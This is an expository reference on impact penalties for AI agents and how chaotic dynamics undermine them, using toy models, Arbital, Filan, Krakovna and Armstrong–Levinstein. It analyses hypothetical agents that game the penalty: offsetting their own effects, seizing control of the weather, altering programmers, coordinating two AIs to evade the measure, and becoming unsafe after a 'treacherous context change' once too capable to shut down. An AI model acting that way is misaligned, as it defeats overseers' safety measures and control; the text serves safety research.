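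How small the weight β must be depends on the size of the common charge, C. Let D be the extra deviation for the ice age. Normal cooling beats doing nothing if βC is less than 10, and it beats the ice age if βD is more than 2. Some β meets both conditions only if C is less than five times D. In the table, C is 1 and D is 5, so any β between 0.4 and 10 works. But C includes every storm and every birth that the action reshuffles. If C is 100 and D is still 5, β has to be below 0.1 for the agent to do anything useful and above 0.4 for it to avoid the ice age. No β meets both conditions, so as the designer lowers β, the agent switches directly from doing nothing to causing the ice age.

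Subtracting C from the penalty would work if C were exactly the same for every action. But when C is around 100, a random variation of 5% in C is as large as the extra deviation for an ice age. A measure with a ceiling is worse, because D adds nothing once the reshuffled weather has brought the measure to its maximum.

Paralysis also requires doing nothing to be exempt from the penalty. Arbital points out that internal decisions have effects too, since transistors move electrons when they switch. If the baseline is a world in which nobody ever turned the computer on, an agent that thinks for a while and then takes the noop has already warmed the air, so the noop carries the charge C as well. With the molecules-only measure, the three scores become −β, 10 − β and 12 − β, and the ice age scores highest at every value of β. The agent then behaves as if it had no impact penalty, an outcome Arbital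 describes. Lindner and colleagues predict inactivity because an idle agent matches the baselines they discuss.

### The same problem in ethics

MacAskill and Mogensen describe a human version of paralysis. On many moral views, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to benefit people. They imagine enchanted dice that save a life on a low roll and kill somebody on a high one, and each roll pays a dollar. If the chances are equal and a death caused counts twice as much as a life saved, the expected value of a roll is ½ − 1 = −½ lives, plus a dollar, so a decent person wouldn't roll. Driving to the supermarket is a similar gamble, because it will cause some deaths and prevent others, and the driver gains only groceries. These moral views therefore seem to require staying at home and moving as little as possible.

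MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd. They think the most promising way to avoid it is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-term future. An impact penalty has a worse problem than the moral view because it typically counts a life saved as a change too, so the good and bad effects don't even partly cancel.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument mentions the objection that staying still doesn't avoid the problem, because a person who freezes in place also starts chains of causes reaching far into the future. MacAskill and Mogensen are sceptical of this objection, but concede that some other way of merely letting the future happen might be better. The designer of an impact penalty can settle the question by making idleness the baseline, so that idleness has no impact by definition. That gives the agent a clear instruction, but it doesn't make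 the idle world any safer than the others.

### Harm that costs nothing extra

Permissiveness is more dangerous than paralysis, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. A designer who sees an idle robot and lowers the penalty's weight may make the penalty too permissive.

Arbital calls this "chaotic permissiveness". If any action will move all the air in the atmosphere, the agent might as well choose where the air ends up. Filan's list includes a second data-centre case of this kind, in which the AI can send hurricanes over industrial countries so that they emit less greenhouse gas and the building becomes easier to cool. The total number of hurricanes stays the same. A measure of average temperature might have detected the ice age, but a count of hurricanes doesn't detect this harm, which comes from where they go. Whether an agent could aim a hurricane is a separate question, and the ice-age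 case doesn't require that ability.

The agent may also try to eliminate the chaos. Arbital describes an AI that builds a weather-control system so that its later actions will no longer disturb the weather. If each of a hundred tasks would add a penalty of 1 for disturbing the atmosphere, an agent that is penalized 1 for installing the system and nothing afterwards reduces its total penalty from 100 to 1. Yet taking control of the world's weather is an enormous impact by any ordinary standard.

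### Failure after the agent improves

Arbital adds that a penalty of this kind may work well at first. An agent in training might have a crude model of the world in which knocking over a vase affects only the vase and walking around it affects nothing, so the penalty separates the two actions as intended. Once the agent learns about air currents, weather and human conception, both actions change nearly everything in its new model, and the same penalty no longer influences what it does. Arbital calls this a "treacherous context change", in which a system that was safe in training becomes unsafe in use, possibly when it is already too intelligent for people to shut down.

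Success in the sushi belt and rescued vase test environments offers little reassurance, because they have no weather and an agent can pass every test in them and still fail in this way. Most current AI weather models miss the fast early growth of small disturbances, so if an agent relied on one, its penalties could change sharply when the model was replaced with a better one.

Keeping the agent's model crude is an unattractive solution. Lindner and colleagues agree that the incentive to do nothing grows as an agent gets better at predicting details, but an agent also needs good predictions to avoid ordinary side effects. A robot that can't predict the weather may also fail to predict that it will break a vase.

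### Why a more detailed description doesn't help

The problem may only be that tracking individual molecules is a poor way to describe the world. Filan suggests that a penalty could instead use the average momentum in each region, which might be enough to distinguish normal cooling from an ice age. This works by leaving out detail. Adding more variables would make the problem worse, because chaos will change nearly all of them.

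Leaving out detail also has limits. Lindner and colleagues note that a coarser description doesn't make the world less sensitive to small changes, and that the effects can show up in coarse features such as the weather on a given day. Small changes can also affect who is born. Suppose a robot's detour means that Anna is never conceived and Ben is born instead. Any sensible description of the world includes who is in it, so the two histories would still differ. The designer could remove this difference by recording only the number of people, but then the penalty would also be zero if the robot killed someone in a year when one extra child was born.

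Tracking only the people who are alive when the agent acts doesn't solve the problem, because chaos affects them too. This restriction would exclude Anna's conception and still count her death. However, about 100 people die on American roads every day, and a small change in traffic changes which people die. A description that includes these deaths will differ between almost any two histories, but omitting deaths would also omit killings by a robot.

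Filan suspected that impact penalties would work in the real world only with a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. In that case, designers might as well teach the AI human values directly instead. Filan called this more of an impression than a belief. Yudkowsky was more hopeful in 2015, and imagined aliens with quite different minds working on the same problem. It seems easy to picture them inventing a measure of big effects that people would also accept as safe, which suggests that the idea doesn't depend on human values. But their measure would have to treat a killing differently from a change in who is conceived, and it isn't obvious that the aliens would see a reason to do that.

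## The three baselines in a chaotic world

Chaos affects the three standard baselines differently, a distinction missing from the butterfly-effect objection. The toy world below, invented for this reference, is small enough to work through by hand.

The world contains a vase and a "weather number", w, on a circle of length 1, so 0.99 and 0.01 are only 0.02 apart. At every step w doubles and wraps round, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any action except the noop also adds a millionth to w. The deviation measure between two worlds is the distance between their weather numbers, plus 1 if the vase is broken in only one of them. The weather distance is at most 0.5 and averages 0.25 for two unrelated points.

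Doubling w also doubles the gap between two histories, so a gap of a millionth grows to 0.26 in 18 steps. After that, the gap jumps around between 0 and 0.5 and averages 0.25.

An episode lasts 100 steps. At step 1 the agent can do nothing and earn 0 points, cross the room carefully and earn 9, or cross it carelessly and earn 10 but break the vase. The table gives total penalties over the episode, before they are multiplied by the weight β.

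| Baseline | Never acting | One harmless action at step 1 | A harmless action at every step | Extra for breaking the vase at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | about 25 | about 25 | about 25 | 100 |
| Inaction | 0 | about 21 | about 21 | 100 |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, γ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 4 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.21 | 21 | 1 |

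### The starting state: everyone pays

The weather drifts away from its starting value whether or not the agent acts, so idle and busy agents both incur a penalty of about 0.25 per step. The careful crossing scores 9 − 25β and doing nothing scores −25β, so the weather penalty cancels out. The agent crosses carefully whenever β is above 0.01, and the weather sets no upper limit on β. The oldest and crudest baseline handles butterfly effects best because it gives the noop no special advantage.

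Krakovna and colleagues found a constant penalty like this in their sushi-belt experiments. One agent's penalty used the starting-state baseline and measured how hard it was to get back to the start. The moving belt made getting back impossible, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 whatever the agent did. The agent behaved much like one with no penalty and left the sushi alone.

If the world also contains a machine that holds the weather still, an agent that switches it on at step 1 keeps w at its starting value and avoids about 25β in penalties. For β = 1, that is more than it can earn by crossing the room. If the machine only becomes available later, the agent does best to wait until w happens to return close to its starting value before switching it on. The weather comes within 0.01 of that value about once in 50 steps. Holding the weather still is interference, like taking the sushi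 off the belt, but it affects a whole atmosphere.

Wainwright and Eckersley found something similar in *SafeLife 1.0*. Their worlds follow Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Some levels also contain "spawners", which keep creating new life at random. They trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting condition. In a region of spawners, such an agent would destroy the spawners to stop them from making new patterns. The penalty made agents more harmful to the random patterns than they were without it.

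The penalty also made training harder. Large negative rewards arrived soon after each episode began, and their apparent randomness obscured the reward for the task. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, even a mild penalty almost completely prevented it from doing so, without making it any safer.

Chaos can disrupt learning even when nothing is random. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers two states that differ by the smallest amount a computer can store. Their futures diverge, so their long-run rewards may be very different. An agent that learns only the average reward can therefore be badly misled. An agent that learned the whole spread of possible rewards trained more smoothly.

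### Inaction from the start: an admission fee

With the inaction baseline, an agent that never acts receives no penalty. An agent that acts at step 1 accumulates a penalty of only about 0.26 over the first 18 steps, then about 0.25 per step for the rest of the episode, for a total of about 21.

Later actions add nothing to the penalty on average, because once the two weather numbers have become unrelated, a further nudge replaces one unrelated number with another. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to avoid acting in the first place, but no reason to hold back afterwards.

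The careful crossing scores 9 − 21β and the careless one 10 − 121β, so the agent still crosses carefully and leaves the vase intact for any β between 0.01 and about 0.43. But this world has very few weather numbers. With 1,000 of them, the penalty rises to about 21,000β, and the agent acts only if β is below about 0.0004. Protecting the vase still requires a β above 0.01, so no value of β gets the agent to cross carefully.

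A sufficiently clever agent can cancel most of the penalty. Suppose that after acting at step 1 it makes the same tiny movement at steps 2, 3, 4, 6, 11 and 14. The gap, in millionths, runs 1, 3, 7, 15, 30, 61 and so on, reaches 15,625 at step 14, and then doubles at each step to exactly 1,000,000 at step 20. That is once round the circle, so the weather is back on its baseline path and stays there if the agent makes no more movements. The total penalty is 1 instead of 21. The agent has offset its effect on the weather with six movements that serve no other purpose. This depends on the toy's exact arithmetic, and nobody could do the same calculation for the real atmosphere.

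The table also assumes that the agent simulates the baseline exactly. If its first measurement is off by a millionth, the simulation is useless after about 20 steps. An agent that has never acted then finds a difference of about 0.25 per step and is penalized for it, unless the designer adds a rule that exempts inaction.

The simulation can also run out of digits. Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place left, and wrapping round drops the first digit. A standard computer number holds 53 binary digits, so after about 53 steps the simulated weather reaches exactly zero and stays there.

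### Stepwise inaction: a toll on every action

Because the stepwise baseline goes back only one step, the gap is always a millionth. The total penalty for a hundred actions is 0.0001β, so the butterfly effect adds almost nothing to the penalty.

Delayed harm, such as the vase dropped from a building, has vanished too. Rollouts bring it back into the penalty, and the weather comes back with it. Krakovna and colleagues weight the steps of a rollout by a discount factor γ, so that later differences count for less. Applied to the toy world's distance, their formula gives a penalty for each action of

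(1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · d(Nᵏ(sₜ); Nᵏ⁺¹(sₜ₋₁))

The factor 1 − γ scales the sum so that a permanent difference of 1, such as a broken vase, counts as 1. The weather gap is small while it grows over the first 18 steps and averages 0.25 afterwards, so the later steps contribute about 0.25 · γ¹⁸. For γ = 0.9 this is 0.038, and the first 18 steps add about 0.005, for a total of roughly 0.04. For γ = 0.99 the two parts are 0.209 and 0.002, or 0.21 together.

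The agent incurs this penalty for every action, not just once, because each comparison starts afresh from the current weather. This penalizes longer, more cautious routes. Suppose that walking around the vase takes five more actions than walking through it. At γ = 0.99 those five actions add 5 × 0.21 = 1.05 to the penalty, while breaking the vase adds 1, so the agent breaks the vase. Raising β doesn't help, since β multiplies both penalties. At γ = 0.9 the detour would need to be about 24 actions longer for the agent to break the vase. But with 1,000 weather numbers and γ = 0.99, a single extra step adds a larger penalty than breaking 200 vases.

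A designer could lower the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.5, even 1,000 weather numbers add only about 0.01 to the penalty for an action, and a vase that breaks at once still adds 1. But a vase that breaks ten steps later adds only 0.001, a tenth of what the weather numbers add. A low discount factor therefore works like a short time window, and misses harms that arrive as late as the butterfly effects do.

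### Why the agent would want to control the weather

Such a penalty gives an agent a reason to build the weather-control system that Arbital describes. In one version, the AI's first task is to paint all cars pink, and it uses paint made of tiny machines that quietly set up the system. The system comes too late to undo the first task's effect on the weather, but it lets the AI avoid the penalty on later tasks.

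In the toy world, stopping the weather incurs a penalty of about 0.25 under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, because the frozen number soon bears no relation to the one that would have kept moving. Afterwards a nudge of a millionth stays a millionth. The machine saves as much penalty as it incurs if the agent has two more actions to take at γ = 0.99, or about six at γ = 0.9. The penalty for stopping the weather is low because it compares the two worlds at matching moments, and weather that has stopped for ever is on average no further from the baseline than weather that has merely changed.

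With inaction from the start as the baseline, the agent can't lower its penalty by stopping the weather, because the baseline weather keeps changing. It has to steer the weather along the path it would have taken had the agent never acted. Arbital describes an extreme version in which an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state had the AI done nothing. The AI might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had stayed idle.

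Without rollouts, the stepwise baseline gives no such incentive, because an agent penalized a millionth per action has no reason to give up 0.25 to avoid that penalty.

One remedy is to forbid the agent to plan across tasks, so that it never considers future penalties, but Arbital notes a difficulty first observed by Stuart Armstrong. Two AIs might have the same task, and each might be set to take over if the other did nothing. Each one compares its own work with a world in which the other does the work instead, and finds that it has almost no impact. An agent could build such a backup during its first task and then incur almost no penalty on its second. To count the backup as an impact, the agent has to consider how its present actions affect later penalties, which also gives it a reason to control the weather.

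A one-off task limits the incentive but does not remove it, since at γ = 0.99 even a task of three actions is long enough to make weather control worthwhile. In practice, the incentive's strength depends on whether control is feasible and on what else the penalty counts. A machine that could hold the real atmosphere still would presumably disturb many other things, and a penalty that counted those disturbances might outweigh the benefit of control.

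### A thousand weather numbers and a lucky draw

So far the weather has acted only through its average. With more weather numbers, the variation around the average matters as well.

In a world with 1,000 of them, suppose every action shifts each one by its own amount of up to a millionth. The shifts differ because equal shifts would make all the gaps grow in step. After about 25 steps, each gap is effectively a random number between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.144. The sum of the gaps averages 250, with a standard deviation of 0.144 × √1000, or about 4.6.

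Suppose the penalty compares the two worlds at a single later moment, as the rollouts of Turner and colleagues do. The agent simulates one history for the careful crossing and one for the careless crossing. Breaking the vase adds 1 to the careless total, but the difference between the two weather totals has a standard deviation of about 6.5. About 44% of the time, the careless crossing therefore gets the lower penalty by chance, and the agent breaks the vase.

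This gets worse as the agent has more options. An agent that can choose among 1,000 slightly different departure times will typically find one whose simulated weather total is about 15 below average, and it would break fourteen vases to get that lower total.

The bargain usually exists only in the simulation. No simulation follows the real weather for long, so the real weather total will be another random draw, near 250 as usual, and the vase will still be broken.

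Adding up the penalty over all 100 steps reduces the effect, because the vase stays broken while the random differences in weather keep changing. The broken vase then adds 100 to the total penalty, and the difference in weather totals has a standard deviation of about 58, so the careless crossing gets the lower penalty only about 4% of the time. With a million weather numbers, that rises back to 48%. An agent could also average over many simulated histories, but this changes what the penalty compares.

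### Shared and independent chance

The toy weather has been deterministic so far. Suppose a random gust also moves w by up to a thousandth at every step. A simulator can then set the gusts for the two histories in two ways.

If the two histories get independent gusts, they drift apart even when the agent does nothing, and within about ten steps the gap is as large as for two unrelated worlds. The noop is therefore penalized like any other action. If both histories get the same gusts, an idle agent's gap stays at zero, so the noop incurs no penalty. An active agent's gap still starts at a millionth and doubles at each step through the butterfly effect, because the shared gusts cancel but the agent's nudge does not.

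People who simulate epidemics have studied this choice closely, because they also compare a world with an intervention against one without. Let X and Y be the numbers of infections in the two runs. The variance of the difference, which measures how noisy the comparison is, is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y)

Using the same random draws in both worlds makes the covariance positive, because a run with unlucky draws has many infections in both. If each variance is 100 and the covariance is 90, the variance of the difference falls from 200 to 20, so a tenth as many runs give the same accuracy.

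Starting both runs from the same random seed isn't enough to achieve this, as Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) explain in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. Most programs take random numbers from a single list, in order. Suppose one run of an epidemic simulation includes a placebo vaccine. The program draws an extra number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, so every later event gets a different number from the list, and different people fall ill even though the vaccine has no effect.

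Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2". Person 2 then gets the same random number for that event in both runs, whatever happened to person 1. An agent that simulates its own baseline would need something similar, or its penalty would include a butterfly effect that exists only in the software.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) measured the limits of matched chance in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. They simulated a circumcision programme that reduces men's risk of catching HIV. In many pairs of runs with ordinary random numbers, the programme wrongly appeared to cause infections, but this was rare with matched numbers. Five years after the programme began, matching cut the number of runs needed to estimate infections averted by a factor of 24. The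 factor fell to 2.3 at 20 years and 1.4 at 50 years, because by then the programme's real effects had spread to nearly everyone in the simulation.

Somebody also has to decide which events in the two worlds count as the same. In an example from Buffalo and colleagues, a patient has an appointment with one nurse in the first world and with another nurse in the second, because the first nurse is absent. The patient's luck could be tied to the appointment, in which case it carries over, or to the pairing of patient and nurse, in which case it doesn't. They regard this as a modelling decision that no program can make automatically. Some events have no counterpart. If a vaccine saves somebody who later has children, nothing in the world without the vaccine matches what happens to those children. The same problem arises for an impact penalty whenever a robot's detour changes who is born.

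### Reconstructing the weather that never happened

Outside a simulator, there is no random seed to reuse, so Krakovna and colleagues doubted that anyone could give a baseline the same chance events as the real world. At best, an agent can infer those events from its observations, then estimate what would have happened with the same events and a different action.

In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure on two standard chaotic systems (Lorenz's simplified model of atmospheric convection and the Rössler system) and a non-chaotic model of population growth. For each system, they simulated a "real" history and added random disturbances and measurement error, in four combinations of strength. A statistical method then estimated the hidden states, the disturbances and the constants in the equations from the noisy measurements. They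 used 200 guesses for the constants and, for each of those, 200 guesses for the state.

Finally, Aalaila and colleagues asked what would have happened from a slightly different start. For the chaotic systems, they shifted one coordinate by 0.0001 and reran the model with the inferred disturbances, using either the true constants, the best estimates, or constants drawn at random from the range the data allowed. They compared each result with the path the exact equations gave from the shifted start.

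In the Lorenz system, the reconstruction began to diverge from the reference path at around step 500 with the true constants, near step 300 with estimated constants, and near step 10 with constants drawn from the plausible range. The population model was shifted much further, from 10 to 20, but it stayed close to its reference path when the constants were known or only slightly wrong.

The comparison is a little unfair to the method because the reconstructions contained random disturbances and the reference path did not, so even a perfect reconstruction of the disturbances would not have matched that path. In other respects the test favored the method. It had the correct equations, the full record of measurements and systems with only three variables, none of which an agent in a real city would have.

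The method's estimates of what actually happened stayed accurate even when its estimates of what would have happened otherwise were far off. Researchers usually check a model against observations, and a model of the Lorenz system could pass that check with a baseline that was already wrong. An agent penalized according to such a baseline could not detect the error from its own forecasts.

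## Comparing probabilities instead of single histories

One repair to impact penalties is to penalize an action for changing the probability of an outcome instead of for changing the outcome itself. A robot that crosses a street in Lyon will change where next month's storms form, but it won't make storms more common, or more likely over any particular town. Because this penalty depends only on how likely each kind of weather was, nobody needs to reconstruct the exact weather that would have occurred had the robot not crossed.

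### The drop of ink

Suppose somebody puts a drop of ink in a glass of water and stirs. Two specks of ink that began side by side soon end up far apart, which is sensitive dependence. The drop as a whole spreads until every part of the glass holds the same share of ink, and by then nobody can tell where the drop went in. Physicists call this *mixing*. If A is an event at time 0 and B an event at a later time t, a system is mixing when

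P(B at time t | A at time 0) → P(B) as t → ∞

In words, knowing about A eventually says nothing about B.

Park applies this to Lorenz's butterfly, holding the rest of the atmosphere fixed and comparing all the slightly different ways the butterfly might flap its wings with all the slightly different ways it might not. Each exact motion either leads to a tornado in Texas or doesn't. The motions that do are scattered through both groups and make up almost the same proportion of each, so flapping barely changes the probability of a tornado.

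But the tornado does depend on the flap. Suppose the chance of a tornado in a given town on a given afternoon is one in 100,000, and one has just struck. Without the flap, the weather would have been different but the chance of a tornado would still have been one in 100,000, so the tornado would almost certainly not have happened. Park concludes that whether the flap "caused" the tornado has no settled answer, because people learned to use the word in cases where the outcome depends on an event and the event also changes its probability.

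A sneeze in London just before the tornado touches down also leaves the tornado's probability unchanged, but for a different reason, since the tornado will strike whether or not anyone sneezes. A penalty on changed probabilities is therefore zero for both the sneeze and the flap, while a penalty on changed histories is zero only for the sneeze.

### Two ways to measure the difference

Let Y be the outcome if the agent acts and Y₀ the outcome if it doesn't. The expected distance between single histories is then E[ d(Y; Y₀) ], as in the earlier hurricane example. A penalty on probabilities can instead use the total variation distance:

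D = ½ · Σᵧ | P(Y = y) − P(Y₀ = y) |

D is 0 if the odds are identical, and 1 if no outcome is possible in both cases.

Suppose the outcome is whether a storm hits a town in a certain week, far enough in the future for mixing to be complete, and the chance of a hit is 10%. If an action doesn't change this chance, the storm hits in one history and misses in the other with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The expected distance is therefore 0.18, but D is zero. If a harmful action raises the chance to 12%, the expected distance rises only to 0.196, a difference that would be easy to lose among a thousand other variables. D rises to 0.02, so a penalty based on D applies only to the harmful action.

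D also doesn't require matching chance events between two simulations, because it depends only on the probabilities within each. But estimating D takes a lot of computing time. To estimate that rise of two percentage points to within about half a point, an agent would need nearly 8,000 simulated runs with the action and as many without it.

### A noisy wire and a billion variables

Armstrong and Levinstein turned the idea into a full proposal for a very powerful AI. Its designers send the start signal down a wire that passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal arrives and the AI starts, and ¬X is the event that the AI stays off. The baseline is the world given ¬X, so it is a version of inaction from the start.

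The noise is needed because probabilities "given ¬X" make sense only if ¬X could happen. The designers can make the chance of ¬X as small as they like, so the AI will almost certainly run. Armstrong and Levinstein would also keep the AI in a sealed box, so that people outside can't tell whether it is on and so can't react to its mere existence.

Comparing complete worlds fails at once, because every complete world either contains a running AI or doesn't, and so has probability zero on one side of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore use a coarse description, a list V of millions or billions of varied quantities. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. The penalty is the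 largest change in the probability of any combination v of values:

R = maxᵥ | P(V = v | X) − P(V = v | ¬X) |

Nobody has to measure these quantities, since the AI estimates their probabilities from its own model. The definitions can also be rough, so "closing numbers" might mean whatever signal comes down a certain wire. But quantities too closely tied to the AI have to be left out. For example, the AI's own electricity use would reveal X, though the whole county's use probably wouldn't.

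Armstrong and Levinstein hope that no AI could gain much power without disturbing at least one quantity on such a long list. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every quantity to any value, so the penalty has to stop it before it gains that control.

Because R is a maximum, it can be tiny even when the world changes a great deal. Suppose that V has ten quantities, each with ten equally likely values, which makes ten billion equally likely combinations. An ice age then moves every quantity into a new range, again with ten billion equally likely combinations. No combination's probability has changed by more than one ten-billionth, so R is one ten-billionth. R is large only when the AI makes some particular combination much more likely, for example by forcing the whole world into one chosen state. Armstrong and Levinstein were worried about that kind of AI, and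 they mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might also work.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* suggests adding up the differences over all combinations, as D does. The ice age then gets the highest possible value, 1, but with a very long list, harmless work can get nearly the same value. Suppose an AI's ordinary activity shifts each of a billion independent quantities by a ten-thousandth of its standard deviation. For any one quantity, D is about 0.00004, too small to notice. For the whole list, the shifts combine to about 3.2 standard deviations and D is about 0.89, so D can saturate even without chaos. A designer could instead compute D for each quantity separately and take the largest value, but this would miss changes in how quantities vary together.

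### Would anybody be able to tell?

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring impact by how hard it would be to find out, decades later, whether the AI had ever run. They compare the AI with someone who lived in 19th-century London and left no record. If nobody today can tell whether this person existed, their impact was presumably very low.

Formally, an ideal reasoner receives a random share ρ of all the data in some slice of the future, say 50 years ahead. The measure is the smallest ρ at which the evidence is expected to favour "on" over "off", or the reverse, by more than ten to one. If each item of data favours "on" by a factor of 1.01, the reasoner needs about 232 items, because 1.01²³² is just over 10. If each favours it by a factor of 1.5, the reasoner needs only six. As printed, the measure rises as the AI gets harder to detect, so a designer would have to use something like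 1 − ρ as the penalty instead.

This version is fragile in a chaotic world. A reasoner that knows the exact state of the atmosphere on the day of the signal can calculate the weather 50 years later with and without the AI, then use a single day's weather report to tell which history happened. The AI is undetectable only to a reasoner with less precise knowledge of the past. Serious harm could also go undetected, since the archives might look exactly the same if somebody had murdered the forgotten Londoner in infancy.

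### Getting useful work out of it

An AI can predict some of its effects even in a chaotic world, so comparing probabilities does not remove them. For example, if the AI does anything visible, people may report and discuss it, and this may influence economic policy or later AI research. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore worry that there may again be no penalty weight at which the AI is both useful and safe.

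Their simplest remedy is to exempt the AI's message, O, from the penalty:

R = maxᵥ | P(V = v | X, O) − P(V = v | ¬X, O) |

If the AI stays off, a random generator sends a message instead, so every message has some chance of appearing without the AI. The penalty then covers every effect the AI has except those of its message. The message can still be very dangerous.

A variant of the penalty exempts one specified result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or a random draw does if the AI is off, and the owners make an announcement if that stock beats all the others. Without the AI, the chance of an announcement would be one in a thousand. The penalty compares only worlds with the announcement, so it penalizes the AI for differences from a world in which the random draw happened to pick the best stock.

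In another scheme, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid, and each supplies one coordinate. Each assumes that the other is off and the laser will miss, so it can treat its own coordinate as low-impact. Because both are on, the laser hits and deflects the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on. Armstrong and Levinstein also list as a known risk that harmful effects might add up in the same way.

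### The data centre again

In Filan's data-centre case, the AI can do nothing, cool the building normally or start an ice age. Suppose the world's average temperature varies by about a tenth of a degree from year to year. Normal cooling barely changes the probabilities of different temperatures, so D is about 0. An ice age lowers the temperature by several degrees, so D is about 1. With the earlier rewards of 0, 10 and 12, the three choices score 0, 10 and 12 − β. The AI cools the building normally for any β above 2. There is no longer an upper limit on β, because the penalty that both actions incurred for reshuffling the weather is gone.

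Comparing probabilities works only with suitable variables, and the positions of individual air molecules are still not useful. After a few years of stirring, a given molecule could be almost anywhere in the atmosphere whichever plan the AI chose, so both plans get almost no penalty. The ice age does lower the molecules' speeds, by about 1% for a drop from 15°C to 10°C, but their average speed over a region is just a measure of temperature.

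Mixing removes only the effect of a system's starting state, so it doesn't erase the ice age. Park notes that the range of states the weather moves through itself shifts with the seasons and the chemical composition of the air. An ice age requires this kind of change in the conditions that drive the weather, and the probabilities of different weather stay changed for as long as those conditions do.

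The AI in Filan's other data-centre case would also get a penalty for sending hurricanes over industrial countries, because this raises those countries' chance of being hit.

The same goes for killings. About 100 people die on United States roads each day, so a given resident's chance of dying that way on a given day is about one in 3.4 million, and a robot's detour barely changes it. A robot that fatally runs somebody over raises that person's chance to 1. The description also needs to include totals. If careless delivery vans doubled the number of road deaths, each resident's daily risk would still be under one in a million, but the daily total would rise by about ten standard deviations.

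In a comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would use nanotechnology to cancel butterfly effects and push the world back toward the path it would have taken. If the penalty compares probabilities, controlling the weather this way is a poor strategy for avoiding future penalties. The baseline is then a wide spread of possible weather rather than a single path, and an atmosphere held to one course is very different from that spread.

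The AI still has an incentive to offset effects that it can predict. In an example from Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the world's death statistics constant, which means other people have to die. Comparing probabilities doesn't prevent this, because a lower death rate is a real change in the probabilities.

### Apricots or biscuits

Armstrong and Levinstein illustrate their view of chance effects with a very close election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. They don't think this should count as high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung such an election. For them, impact depends on what somebody could have predicted in advance.

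Filan made this into a test case called Apricots or Biscuits. Without the AI, the voter, Charlie, would eat apricots and vote for Alice. He would prefer biscuits, but eating them would lead him to vote for Bob. On Armstrong and Levinstein's view, the AI should make the biscuits. Filan was less sure, because an AI allowed to change many closely balanced outcomes could have a lot of influence over important features of the world. He expected most impact penalties to result in Charlie eating apricots.

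Under a penalty on probabilities, whether the AI serves biscuits or apricots depends on what it knows. If Charlie is so unpredictable that Alice's chance of winning is 50% after either breakfast, D is 0 and the AI serves him biscuits. If the AI knows that biscuits will lead to Bob's election, D is 1, and it can avoid the penalty only by serving apricots.

Filan's worry is most serious between these extremes. Suppose an AI influences 10,000 close yes-or-no decisions and raises the chance of a yes in each from 50% to 51%. D is only 0.01 for each decision alone. But the expected number of yeses rises from 5,000 to 5,100, an increase of two standard deviations, and D for the total is about 0.68. A penalty computed one decision at a time would miss most of this influence.

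Armstrong suggested a stranger version to Filan, in which only the AI can cook a "mega-breakfast" that is better than any other, and Charlie's vote depends on whether he gets it. Filan leaned toward the normal breakfast and thought this also counted in favour of the apricots. The cases differ, though, because many other cooks might have served Charlie biscuits, while only the AI could have served the mega-breakfast.

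### Who chooses the variables?

The data-centre example worked because somebody thought of average temperature, which fits Filan's suspicion that a penalty needs a description of the world close to the one people use. Arbital likewise argues that the choice of which variables an AI shouldn't disturb depends heavily on human values.

Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to use billions of varied quantities, so that no single choice of quantity matters much and an AI would have to find a harmful plan that affects none of them. This may well catch an attempt to take over the world. It is less convincing for smaller harms, since a billion readings of air pressure and stock prices might not reveal that one person had died.

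Adding a variable for each person doesn't settle how much each variable should count. When a robot moves a cup from the table to the shelf, the probability that the cup is on the shelf rises from about 0 to about 1. When the robot kills someone, the probability of that death rises by the same amount. Comparing probabilities removes the accidental effects of chaos, but these two changes still count equally unless someone gives them different weights.

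Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures relies on values more explicitly. It takes a large set of possible goals and checks that knowing whether the AI is on makes little difference to how well we expect any of them to be met. They want the set to include everything people may care about, and suggest that an AI could help choose the goals.

### Before the ink has spread

Mixing takes time, and before it is complete an action can change the odds of quite specific weather. How long this lasts depends on how the agent's disturbance compares with the errors in its measurements. Let a be the size of the disturbance and m the size of the errors, and suppose that both grow at the rate λ. By the earlier formula, the disturbance reaches full size after (1/λ) · ln(Δ/a), and the forecast becomes useless after (1/λ) · ln(Δ/m). The time between the two is

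(1/λ) · ln(a/m)

If the disturbance is a thousand times larger than the errors and both double daily, there are about ten days when the action has visibly changed the weather and the agent can still predict how. If the disturbance is smaller than the errors, there is no such period because the forecast fails before the change becomes visible. A robot's detour surely belongs to this second group, but a large forest fire may not.

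This seems acceptable, because an agent that can foresee a storm resulting from its own fire should get a penalty for it. But the period grows as measurements improve, so the same action can get a larger penalty merely because someone has installed better instruments.

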